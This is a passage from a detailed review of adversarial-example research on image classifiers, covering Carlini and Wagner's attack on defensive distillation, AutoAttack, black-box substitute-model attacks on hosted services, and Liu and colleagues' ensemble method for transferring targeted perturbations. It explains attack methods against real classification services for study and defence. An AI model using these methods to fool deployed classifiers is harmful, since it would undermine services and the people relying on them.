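The distances suggest that an ImageNet photograph lies close to the regions of many labels. Brightening an image by 1% of the pixel range is an L2 change of about 5.2, more than twice the average distance to the hardest of the 100 labels. That much brightening does not change what the photograph shows and usually does not change the network's answer, so the nearby regions must lie in particular directions that ordinary changes rarely follow.

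Why some labels are further away than others is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, start from its exact solution. The distance to the boundary between the true label y and another label t is

(Z_y − Z_t) / ‖g_y − g_t‖

where g_i is the gradient of label i's logit. The numerator is how far t trails, and the denominator is how fast it can catch up. A label with a fairly low score can therefore be closer than the runner-up if its score responds more strongly to changes in the input.

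This formula compares t only with y, but a third label's region can lie between the original image and t's region. In the earlier example, the boundary between A and C on Model 2 is 2 units from the original image, but the nearest point that Model 2 labels C is about 5.1 units away because B's region covers the part in between. This can happen with any label except the nearest, since a region in between would itself be nearer. The averages don't show how much of the extra distance is due to farther boundaries and how much is due to other labels' regions in between.

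Competing labels also make a chosen label less likely to transfer. An attack with κ = 0 stops as soon as the score for t ties with the highest score among the other labels, and that other label may no longer be the true one. In that case, a victim model with slightly different boundaries may output the competing label, which is wrong but is not t.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed their attack partly to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

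The defence modifies softmax by dividing every logit by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities more even when T is high. It then works in four steps:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use this network, at the same temperature, to label the training images with probabilities instead of single labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, still at the high temperature.
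4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

During training, softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to produce confident probabilities. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one.

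Large logits can stop an attack that works from the probabilities, because the gradient it computes becomes zero. Multiplying the logits in the earlier softmax example by 100 reduces the second label's probability from 35% to about 2 in 10^22, and a small change to the input then makes no difference that 32-bit arithmetic can register. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their order, so every decision boundary stays where it was.

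Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits, and it reached the target label for every image on distilled networks too. On MNIST, the temperature had no visible effect on the average distance (the correlation was −0.05), while the success rate of an older attack fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 0.5% at 100. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distances rose by 12% to 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they roughly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60 for a random label. The changes to the images were still small and the attack always succeeded, so distillation isn't much of a defence. Dividing the logits by the temperature again should restore the gradients, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and they say they can't explain why.

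They also broke the defence by transfer, without using the distilled network's gradients. They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and made examples on one with increasing values of κ. Transfer to the other rose steadily and came close to 100% at κ = 20, where the target label is about 485 million times as probable as the runner-up. When they distilled the second network, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. They plotted targeted and untargeted transfer, but their text gives the same figures for both.

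This was early evidence that a chosen label can transfer if the attack pushes the example well past the surrogate's boundary. But a higher κ requires a larger change, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how large the changes were at κ = 20 or 40. Szegedy and colleagues had also improved transfer on MNIST by amplifying their perturbations, so some of the gain may come from size alone. MNIST is also the data set where choosing a label adds the least difficulty.

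### Targeted attacks in robustness tests

Researchers who test a defence usually count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. This is a stricter test than requiring a particular wrong label, because a model may resist attacks aimed at a random label and still be easy to fool with the nearest one. Yet many of these tests now use targeted attacks to find the wrong answers.

The most widely used example is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that researchers wouldn't have to tune their own. Two are untargeted, one a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss and the other a black-box attack that makes random changes. The other two are targeted, and each tries nine target labels per image. One of these uses a margin between logits, as Carlini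 and Wagner did, but divides it by another difference between logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 has no effect on it. A defence therefore can't block this attack with large logits, as distillation blocked earlier attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) still uses AutoAttack as its main measure of robustness.

AutoAttack tries nine target labels per image. These cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet, where AutoAttack picks the ones with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues instead take the 100 labels with the highest logits, rank them by the distance formula above, and target the best nine. On the robust models they tested, this method succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on several where AutoAttack failed, in about a fifth of the time. For two of those images, the labels that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

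Some papers report targeted attacks separately from untargeted ones. *AGFT* (2026), a study of vision-language models, tests both, and its targeted attacks aim for either a random label or the least likely one. Targeted tests show how well a model resists attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, but Carlini and Wagner's distances suggest that these tests will make the model look more robust than untargeted tests do.

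## Liu and colleagues, 2017: do chosen labels transfer between models?

Earlier attacks on hidden models had mostly aimed for errors of any kind. Carlini and Wagner had made a chosen label transfer, but only between MNIST networks. Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to do the same with ImageNet photographs.

### Attacks through a substitute model

One way to attack a hidden model is to build a surrogate from its answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who has neither the victim's gradients nor a large set of training images, but who can send images to the victim and read the labels it returns. Their attack has five steps:

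1. Collect a few images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and ask the victim to label them.
2. Train a network on these images and labels.
3. Make a copy of each image, shifted slightly in the direction in which the network's score for its label changes fastest, and ask the victim to label the copies.
4. Add the copies to the training set, train again, and repeat from step 3.
5. Run the fast gradient sign method on the finished network and send the altered images to the victim.

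The attacker can see from the shifted copies where the victim's labels change, so the surrogate can learn similar decision boundaries without being good at the task. One surrogate, trained on 6,400 images generated from 100 handwritten digits, classified only 67% of MNIST test images correctly. Yet 78.72% of the altered images made on it fooled a network hosted by MetaMind, an online service. With a surrogate whose training images were generated from 150 MNIST test images, the rate was 84.24%. The researchers also attacked a network they had trained themselves to classify German traffic signs, which have 43 labels, and fooled it with 64% to 69% of the altered images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* extends the attack to models hosted by Amazon and Google, with logistic regression as the surrogate. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's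 misclassified 88.94%.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The MetaMind, Amazon and Google figures are for MNIST, with a step size of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any pixel could change by up to 77 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers had themselves uploaded the training images to the services, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, only the model and the training process were hidden.

The attacks were untargeted too, and some wrong labels were much more common than others. As the step size grew, MetaMind's network increasingly labeled the images 4 or 8, whatever digit they showed. At a step size of 0.25, it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s.

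### Five networks and a hundred photographs

Liu and colleagues downloaded five networks already trained on ImageNet. Three of them, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, share a design and differ mainly in depth. The other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, each have a different design. Each network correctly labeled 68% to 75% of ImageNet's validation images.

The researchers randomly selected 100 images that all five models classified correctly and chose a target label for each by hand. For example, the attack had to get an image of broccoli classified as a hamster and an image of a viaduct classified as a window screen.

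The attack starts from the original image and changes the pixel values to lower a loss. In the untargeted version, the loss is −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the true label, so it falls as p_y falls. In the targeted version, the loss is the cross-entropy for the target label. Both versions have a term λ·d that penalises the distance d from the original, but Liu and colleagues set λ to 0 throughout because they had found that the optimiser, Adam, reaches an adversarial example near the starting image without a penalty.

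With λ at 0, the learning rate determines how large the change becomes. Adam scales its steps so that each pixel value first moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. A rate of 0.125 gave an average RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6 for the five surrogates. For their main experiments, the researchers used a rate of 4, which gave an RMSD of about 23. They ran 100 iterations, after which the loss no longer fell. This attack keeps raising the target label's probability after the network's prediction has changed, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack does with a positive κ. The L-BFGS attack instead searches for the smallest change that works.

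### One surrogate

Liu and colleagues made adversarial images on each of five networks and tested them on the other four. In the table, the first number in each cell is the victim's accuracy on the untargeted images, so a low number means good transfer. The second is the matching rate on the targeted images.

| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
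| ResNet-152 | – | 13% / 2% | 18% / 1% | 19% / 1% | 11% / 1% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% / 3% | – | 21% / 3% | 21% / 2% | 12% / 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% / 4% | 20% / 2% | – | 21% / 1% | 18% / 1% |
| VGG-16 | 22% / 2% | 17% / 1% | 17% / 2% | – | 5% / 1% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% / 1% | 38% / 1% | 34% / 0% | 19% / 1% | – |

On average, the victim models misclassified 80% of the untargeted images but assigned the target label to only 1.6% of the targeted ones. The targeted attack did work on the surrogate models, each of which assigned the target label to all 100 images made to fool it.

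The size of the change alone explains part of the untargeted result. When the researchers added Gaussian noise with an RMSD of 23.6, the networks still labelled between 67% (GoogLeNet) and 86% (ResNet-101) of the images correctly. The noise therefore caused errors on 14% to 33% of images, compared with 61% to 95% for the attack, and never produced a target label.

A single gradient step of the same size transferred slightly better than 100 iterations of Adam, leaving victims with an average accuracy of about 18%, compared with 20% for Adam. Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar advantage for one-step attacks. But one-step targeted attacks almost always failed, even on the surrogate.

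Each percentage point in the table is one image, so the difference between a matching rate of 1% and one of 4% means little. But across all 20 pairs, 31 of 2,000 attempts matched. If the victim models had given a random wrong label every time, about two would have matched. The chosen label therefore transfers more often than chance, but far too rarely to help an attacker.

The victim model also sometimes scored the target label highly without ranking it first. The target was among the victim's five highest-scoring labels for 5% to 11% of images when both models were ResNets, and for 1% to 5% in the other pairs. A random ranking would put it there for about 0.5% of images.

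To see whether a larger change would help, Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate until the RMSD was about 31. It didn't help. The matching rates ranged from 0% to 5%, with 30 matches in total instead of 31. This test differs from the one in which Szegedy and colleagues amplified their perturbations, because a new run with a higher learning rate may move the image in a different direction.

These low rates depend on the attack as well as the networks. With random target labels, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a matching rate of 30.5% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 for a baseline attack on a single surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), however, still found an average of only 2%.

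### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues then guessed that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They replaced the loss for one network with a loss for k surrogates together:

minimise −log( (Σ α_i J_i(x\*)) · 1_y\* ) + λ·d(x, x\*)

- **J_i(x\*)** is the list of 1,000 probabilities that surrogate i gives for the altered image x\*.
- **α_i** is the weight of surrogate i. The weights sum to 1, and the researchers made them equal, so with four surrogates the sum is a plain average of four lists.
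- **1_y\*** is a list with a 1 at the target label y\* and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by it picks out the average probability of the target label.
- **−log** turns that probability into the cross-entropy loss.
- **λ·d(x, x\*)** is the penalty on distance, again with λ at 0.

In the earlier two-model example, attacking both models together would mean finding a step such as (−2.6, 4.5), which makes both answer C. This step is more than twice as long as the one that made only Model 1 answer C.

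The formula averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the loss can be low even when one surrogate gives the target label a very low probability. If three surrogates give it a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the average is 0.675 and the loss is only 0.39. Averaging the four separate losses would give 1.8, which would penalise the fourth surrogate's low probability much more heavily. In the experiments, individual surrogates gave the target label for 63% to 99% of the images, compared with 100% when the attack used just one surrogate. Liu and colleagues note that the objective doesn't directly push any individual network's prediction towards the target label.

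Liu and colleagues held out each of the five networks in turn and attacked the other four together. In every iteration, they computed an Adam update for each surrogate, with a learning rate of 8, and added all four updates to the image. After 100 iterations, the RMSD of the targeted images was between 29.7 and 31.1. The table compares the matching rates on the held-out networks with the best rate any single surrogate achieved at an RMSD of about 31.

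| Held-out victim | Best single surrogate | Ensemble of the other four | Target label in the victim's top five (ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% |

The changes were about equally large in both cases, so their size doesn't explain the improvement. These rates count all 100 images, including those that failed on one or more surrogates. The share that fooled the victim may have been higher among images that fooled all four surrogates.

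Untargeted ensemble attacks worked even better, with smaller changes to the images. At an RMSD of about 17, the held-out networks classified at most 6% of the images correctly, and ResNet-152 misclassified all of them. With noise at an RMSD of 19, the same networks were still 78% to 90% accurate. A single gradient step on the same ensembles was much less effective than the full optimisation, leaving accuracies of 19% to 23%.

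The idea soon became standard advice. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers, recommends using an ensemble of surrogates when the attacker can't query the victim model.

### Relatives in the ensemble

The average matching rate was 42% for the ResNets and 17.5% for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, a gap that may come from the choice of networks. When Liu and colleagues held out a ResNet, the ensemble still contained two others, but it contained no network of the same design when they held out VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's design should therefore probably expect a rate closer to 17.5%.

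Liu and colleagues observe that untargeted images made on one ResNet don't necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than images made on VGG-16 do. In their targeted single-surrogate test, however, pairs of ResNets made up 6 of the 20 pairs but produced 15 of the 31 matches. These numbers are small, but they suggest that similarity of design matters more for transferring a chosen label than for causing an error of any kind.

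GoogLeNet may also be unlike the other networks. Its untargeted images transferred worst to the ResNets, which suggests that it shares fewer weaknesses with them. An ensemble containing only one ResNet would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers always used four of the five networks.

The rates are also imprecise because the sample had only 100 images. The 11% for GoogLeNet is consistent with a true matching rate between about 6% and 19%. The rates for the three ResNets range from 38% to 46%, and these differences could be due to chance. The increase for VGG-16, from 1% or 2% to 24%, and the increase for each ResNet are too large to be due to chance.

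All five networks were trained on ImageNet, so the held-out tests can't show whether a chosen label would transfer to a network trained on other photographs. Liu and colleagues used a commercial service to test that.

### The Clarifai test

Clarifai sold image classification over the internet. Liu and colleagues knew neither its models nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they didn't use its answers to build a surrogate. They submitted the 100 original photographs and judged the labels Clarifai returned to be correct. They then submitted 400 altered photographs they had made for the earlier tests. Half of these were untargeted, and most of the untargeted ones fooled the service.

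For the targeted images, the researchers judged whether Clarifai's labels were related to the true label and whether they were close in meaning to the target label.

| Surrogates | Labels unrelated to the true label | Labels close to the target label |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 alone | 57% | 2% |
| All except ResNet-152 | 76% | 18% |

In some of the printed examples, the service returned labels close to the target. For a pug with the target label "sea lion", it returned "sea seal", "ocean" and "sea". For a rosehip with the target label "stupa", a Buddhist monument, it returned "Buddha" and "temple". Other matches were looser. For broccoli with the target label "hamster", it returned "bird" and "animal".

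For all of these figures, the researchers decided for themselves what counted as close, and they don't mention any check by people who didn't know the target labels. But if they applied the same standard to both sets, generous judging can't easily explain the gap between 18% and 2%. The ensemble images had a larger RMSD, about 31 compared with 24, but a similar increase had brought no more matches when the attack used a single surrogate. The ensemble itself is therefore the most likely explanation.

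The 57% and 76% are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report no test of Clarifai with random noise, and a classifier may misread a photograph just because it is noisy. Labels such as "illustration", "print", "texture" and "graphic" recur in the paper's examples but have little to do with the original photographs or the target labels, so Clarifai may have been responding to the visible pattern the attack added to the image.

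ResNet-152 gave the same ensemble images their target label 38% of the time. Clarifai's rate of 18% is therefore surprisingly high for a service with different labels, and suggests the weakness isn't confined to networks with the same label list. The result doesn't show that models trained on entirely separate data have the weakness, because Clarifai may have used ImageNet photographs or one of the same network designs.

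### How large the changes were

An RMSD of 30 is about 12% of the full pixel range and roughly 18 times the distortion in the ostrich examples. It is also more than later researchers usually allow. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, note that an L-infinity limit of 16, the usual one in transfer research, allows an RMSD of at most 16. An attack reaches that maximum only if it changes every pixel value by the full 16. In their tests, the standard iterative attack reached about 7, and versions with momentum, which carry over part of each step into the next, reached about 12. The targeted images in the ensemble test would therefore all exceed this limit if their individual distortions were close to the average. The untargeted ones, at 17, would also be slightly over it.

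Perturbation size strongly affects untargeted transfer. Chen and colleagues compared seven optimisation algorithms on four surrogates, all with an L-infinity limit of 16, and found that those producing a larger RMSD generally transferred better. When they stopped every attack at an RMSD of 15, the differences between the algorithms almost disappeared.

Untargeted transfer also looks harder under the usual size limit than it did in 2017. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran the basic iterative attack on ResNet-50 for 10 iterations. The resulting images caused errors 36.5% of the time in VGG-16, compared with 79% for Liu and colleagues using the same surrogate, and only 7.5% of the time in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. The two tests used different images and numbers of iterations, so the size limit is probably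 not the only reason for the lower rate on VGG-16. Several better attacks in the same benchmark fool VGG-16 more than 80% of the time within the limit.

RMSD doesn't measure whether people would notice such changes. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, measures clear structural changes at L-infinity limits of 16 and 32 and avoids calling either imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (2025) had people judge images altered by attacks with no such limit, which may, for example, change colours across the whole picture. It found no systematic link between how noticeable a change was and how many models it fooled. An altered image may therefore not need to look noisy to transfer, but the 2017 attack changed each pixel value separately and transferred well only when those changes were large.

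Liu and colleagues also tested small changes. With the learning rate at 0.125, the untargeted images had an RMSD of about 1.2 to 1.6, slightly below the 1.7 that Szegedy and colleagues needed on AlexNet. These images fooled the surrogate every time, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly, with an average of 92%. The average error rate of 8% is higher than the rate for Gaussian noise, which was under 3% even with an RMSD of 4.9, about four times as large. It is also close to the 5% to 8% that Szegedy and colleagues found for minimal changes between MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data.

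On ImageNet, when Liu and colleagues made changes as small as those in the ostrich images, the changes mostly fooled only the network they were made on. The changes that transferred well were at least ten times as large. This weakens a claim that readers could easily take from the first paper's abstract, where Szegedy and colleagues describe a "hardly perceptible" perturbation and then say that the same perturbation can make a different network fail. They had measured transfer only on MNIST.

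There is even less evidence for chosen labels. A second ImageNet network would probably not have labeled the altered photographs as ostriches, since target labels rarely transferred from a single surrogate even at an RMSD of 23. But Liu and colleagues report no targeted ensemble attack with an RMSD below about 30, so their results don't show whether a change too small to see, computed using several networks, could make another network give the chosen label.

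## Gradients and decision boundaries compared, 2017

Liu and colleagues compared the gradients and decision boundaries of the same five ImageNet networks to understand why some adversarial images transfer. The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, yet their decision boundaries around the true label nearly coincided.

### Gradients almost at right angles

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over the images, it was 0.03 or 0.04 between two ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and any other network, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and a ResNet. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradients are at right angles for most images. They also reject the linear explanation of transfer for ImageNet because it assumes that separately trained networks learn similar weights.

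The cosines are small, but larger than expected by chance. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.0026 for the 150,528 values of an input image. The reported averages are 4 to 16 times that. Random cosines are also negative as often as positive, so their average over 100 images should be even closer to zero. This comparison is only a guide, because gradients aren't random vectors. If they concentrate on certain parts of the image, they have fewer dimensions in which to differ, and larger cosines become more likely.

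A small positive cosine between two networks' gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer if the step is large. With a cosine of 0.02, a step along VGG-16's gradient raises a ResNet's loss at 2% of the rate of an equal step along the ResNet's own gradient. The single-step attack on VGG-16 had an RMSD of about 24, so to a first approximation it raised the ResNet's loss as much as a step with an RMSD of 0.47 along the ResNet's own gradient. Carlini and Wagner's figures for a different ImageNet network imply that their attack needed an RMSD of about 0.16 to produce any wrong label, and that the weaker DeepFool needed 0.45. By this estimate, it isn't surprising that the VGG-16 step usually fooled the ResNets. The small cosines are evidence against the idea that networks learn closely similar weights, but the linear explanation needs only a positive dot product and a large enough step.

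### Boundaries around one photograph

Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it, and plotted the labels that five networks gave to the altered images. Each network gave the true label only in a central region of this plane, and the boundaries of the five regions lay close together. Each region was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. The three ResNets gave the same first wrong label along the gradient, "orange", although their labels differed farther out.

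The cosines compare the networks' gradients, which give the direction of steepest change at one point, while the outline in the plot shows how far the image can move in a given direction before the label changes. Two networks can have gradients that point in different directions, and their labels can still change at similar distances along the same line.

The gradient also describes how the network behaves close to the original image, while the decision boundary plot covers larger distances. If the networks were linear, moving the image against VGG-16's gradient would make VGG-16 more confident in the true label. But in the plot, even moving against the gradient took the image out of the true label's region, and it did so in a much shorter distance than moving in the random direction. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to what happens at the distances shown. For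 another image, ResNet-152 switched between right and wrong answers several times as the image moved farther along VGG-16's gradient.

The networks differed more close to the original photograph. Only VGG-16 had a small hole inside its true-label region where it gave a wrong label. An image in that hole fools VGG-16 but doesn't transfer, which fits the finding that very small changes transfer poorly. These results come from one photograph and two directions out of 150,528, so they illustrate how transfer could work but don't show how often the boundaries coincide.

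### Why one step misses the target label

For each of the five networks, the single-step targeted attack made 100 images, and only 1 received the target label when tested on that same network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels within reach. A single step moves the image along a line, and the attack can succeed only if that line crosses the target label's region. The plotted plane contained 9 labels for ResNet-50, 10 each for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 each for ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet. A label picked at random from 1,000 would have at most about a 2% chance of appearing in such a plane.

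This can only be part of the explanation, because the plane followed the gradient for the true label. A targeted step moves in the direction that raises the target label's probability fastest, so it should reach the target label more often than a line chosen without regard to that label. In a linear network, a long enough step would succeed unless another label's score rose faster along the same line. Yet most of the attacks failed at every step size, probably because the best direction changes as the image moves, and only an iterative attack can follow it.

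Liu and colleagues plotted a successful targeted attack in a second plane through the anemone fish photograph. One axis ran from the original to the altered image, which they made using four surrogates, every network except ResNet-101. The regions where the surrogates gave the target label lined up well. ResNet-101's region for that label was much smaller, but its centre was in almost the same place. An image just inside the surrogates' regions would therefore miss ResNet-101's, while one near their common centre could reach it. The plot again covers a single photograph, and ResNet-101 didn't give the target label for most of the images made on the same surrogates.

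### The gradient of an ensemble

Single-step attacks were also less effective than full optimisation on ensembles. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's gradient, but this is inconsistent with simple arithmetic. If four gradients of length 1 are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √4 = 2 and dot product 1 with each, so its cosine with each is 0.5. A step along the sum therefore raises each network's loss half as fast as a step along that network's own gradient.

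If the gradients differ in length, the sum lies closer to the longer ones and may be almost orthogonal to the shorter ones. But the squares of the four cosines add to 1, so at least one cosine must be 0.5 or more. The ensemble gradient also worked on the surrogates, since a single untargeted step with an RMSD of about 17 left them 1% to 17% accurate, far below their accuracy under random noise of similar size.

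Unequal gradient lengths may matter more for targeted attacks. The ensemble loss depends on the average probability of the target label, so the surrogate that gives this label the highest probability has the most influence on the gradient. If one network gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others 1 in a million, the first network's loss gradient counts 100 times as much as each of the others, and the first step is close to an attack on that network alone. Single-step targeted attacks on ensembles never had a matching rate above 1%, on either the surrogates or the held-out network.

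The same arithmetic may explain why ensembles help with transfer. If a fifth network's gradient has a cosine of c with each of the four, its cosine with their sum is 4c/2 = 2c. A cosine of 0.02 becomes 0.04, so a step of the same size should have twice the effect on the fifth network. In practice, a single untargeted step on four surrogates fooled the held-out network slightly less often than a step about a third larger on one surrogate. But the doubling can't fully explain why targeted ensemble attacks succeed, because larger changes made on a single surrogate did not produce more matches.

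### Agreement on the same wrong label

Networks often gave the same wrong label even when the attack did not target a particular one. Liu and colleagues made untargeted images on VGG-16 and examined those that fooled both networks in a pair. The two networks gave the same wrong label to 13% to 40% of these images, depending on the pair, and results were similar for single-step attacks. If all 999 wrong labels were equally likely, the two labels would match by chance about 0.1% of the time.

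The wrong labels aren't equally likely, because some seem to suit noisy images. "Jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label on every network except GoogLeNet, where it came second to "prayer rug". But if two ResNets each gave "jigsaw puzzle" for 12% of the images independently, they would both give it for only about 1.4%. A general preference for a few labels therefore explains little of the agreement between networks.

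These figures can be compared with the matching rates for targeted images made on VGG-16 at about the same RMSD. Each entry in the table is out of 100 images.

| Victim | Untargeted: any wrong label | Untargeted: same wrong label as VGG-16 | Targeted: target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| ResNet-101 | 83 | 15 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 19 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 95 | 16 | 1 |

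VGG-16's wrong label transferred in 65 of 400 attempts when the attack could produce any wrong label, but in only 6 when the attacker chose a label far in meaning from the true one. The networks seem to make the same mistakes when those mistakes are easy to reach from a given photograph, but changes that push one network toward an arbitrary label are much less likely to do the same to another.

### Counting the directions that transfer

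In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many different directions of perturbation lead to an error. The more there are, the more likely some of them also work on another model. The experiments used only untargeted attacks, mostly on MNIST.

Tramèr and colleagues start from the gradient, which is the most effective direction for a small step. If a perturbation of a given length needs only a fraction α of the gradient direction's effect to cause an error, there are at most 1/α² suitable directions at right angles to one another, or as many as the input has dimensions if that is fewer. This is because the squares of their cosines with the gradient can't add up to more than 1, and each square must be at least α². The limit is 4 directions for α = 0.5 and 44 for α = 0.15. They show how to construct a set that reaches this limit, then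 check which of its directions actually fool the model.

They allowed an L2 change of 5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is an RMSD of about 46 on the 0 to 255 scale. They also tried random perturbations of the same length within the space spanned by the directions they found.

| Pair of MNIST networks | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the victim | Random perturbations: surrogate fooled | Random perturbations: victim fooled |
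|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The figure of about 25 dimensions in the paper's abstract applies only to the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks, which are closer to those used for photographs, shared only about two of these directions per image.

A more precise attack transferred less well. It searched for perturbations within the region around each image where the fully connected surrogate is exactly linear, and found an average of 2.58 directions per image. When it searched for only one perturbation per image, 17% transferred, compared with 95% for a plain gradient step. On a malware data set, where the attack could change up to 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features, 22 of the 42 successful perturbations per program transferred.

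### Distances between boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. They moved in a straight line from each MNIST test image until one model's classification changed, did the same with a second model, and took the difference between the two distances. They tried three kinds of line: towards the nearest test image with another label, along the adversarial direction, and towards a random point that the model classified differently.

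For most pairs of models, the gap between the decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary, whichever direction was measured. In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network was trained on adversarial examples as a defence. A change of about 2.3 would still reach both boundaries on average, well below the attack's limit of 5. The main exception was a support vector machine used as the surrogate, which gave much larger gaps in the adversarial direction.

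These distances suggest that an MNIST attack need only go about 20% past the surrogate's boundary to fool a similar network. The ImageNet networks' boundaries were much further apart, since changes just large enough to fool one network rarely fooled another. With single steps along VGG-16's gradient, Liu and colleagues needed an RMSD of up to 81 to fool both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on every image. Both papers measured the boundary between the true label and all other labels together. Targeted transfer also depends on the boundaries between one wrong label and another, which Tramèr and colleagues didn't measure.

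### Shifting the average, and a task on which transfer fails

Some transferable perturbations don't require a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues trained models to tell 3s from 7s, then moved each test digit in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other. A shift of length 4 reduced accuracy from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 51% for a quadratic one and from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from almost 100% to 76%.

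They prove that such a shift fools a model if, roughly, the model's internal features preserve the direction between the two class averages and its final layer relies on that direction. The convolutional network didn't meet the first condition. With all ten digits, the attacker can shift an image towards the average of a chosen class. This reduced accuracy to between 2% and 66%, but they don't report how often the models gave the chosen label.

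Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task showing that two accurate but vulnerable models need not share adversarial examples. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

Neither centre pixel reveals the digit by itself, so the linear model ignored them and continued to use the rest of the image. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear model, while changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping both signs, but that would leave the product unchanged, so it presumably means one.) To fool both models, an attacker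 had to combine the two perturbations.

The models were trained on the same images and labels but had separate weaknesses because they had learned different features. The data set is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether this happens with any real one.

### When models make the same mistake

Waseda and colleagues later used this distance between boundaries to study which wrong label the victim gives. They compared networks of different designs, networks of the same design trained separately, and earlier versions of the surrogate, on three data sets with ten labels each. The closer the boundaries were, the more often the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The share of images that fooled the victim at all predicted this even better, with a correlation above 0.99.

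Two networks with the same design and the same starting weights gave different wrong labels for around 20% of images in one targeted single-step test. Larger perturbations increased the number of images that both networks mislabeled in the same way, but did not reduce the number they mislabeled differently. With access to both networks, Waseda and colleagues could also alter a single image so that each network gave it a different wrong label of their choosing. On CIFAR-10, this worked 92% of the time for two such networks.

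Waseda and colleagues found that adding a second surrogate made different networks' mistakes more alike. When they attacked ResNet-18 alone, 63% of VGG-16's errors had the same label as ResNet-18's. When they attacked ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, this rose to 80%, and the number of shared mistakes in 5,000 images rose from 426 to 842. But the number of images that failed to fool ResNet-18 also rose, from 414 to 1,988. They attribute the greater similarity to features that several networks use in common.

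Another test used a data set of 100 aircraft types, where agreement by chance would be about 1%. For targeted attacks on ResNet-18, only 6% to 10% of VGG-16's errors had the same label as ResNet-18's. Untargeted attacks produced shared mistakes much more often, as they had on ImageNet. When the two networks gave different labels after an untargeted single-step attack, the labels tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer.

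### Gradient similarity in later work

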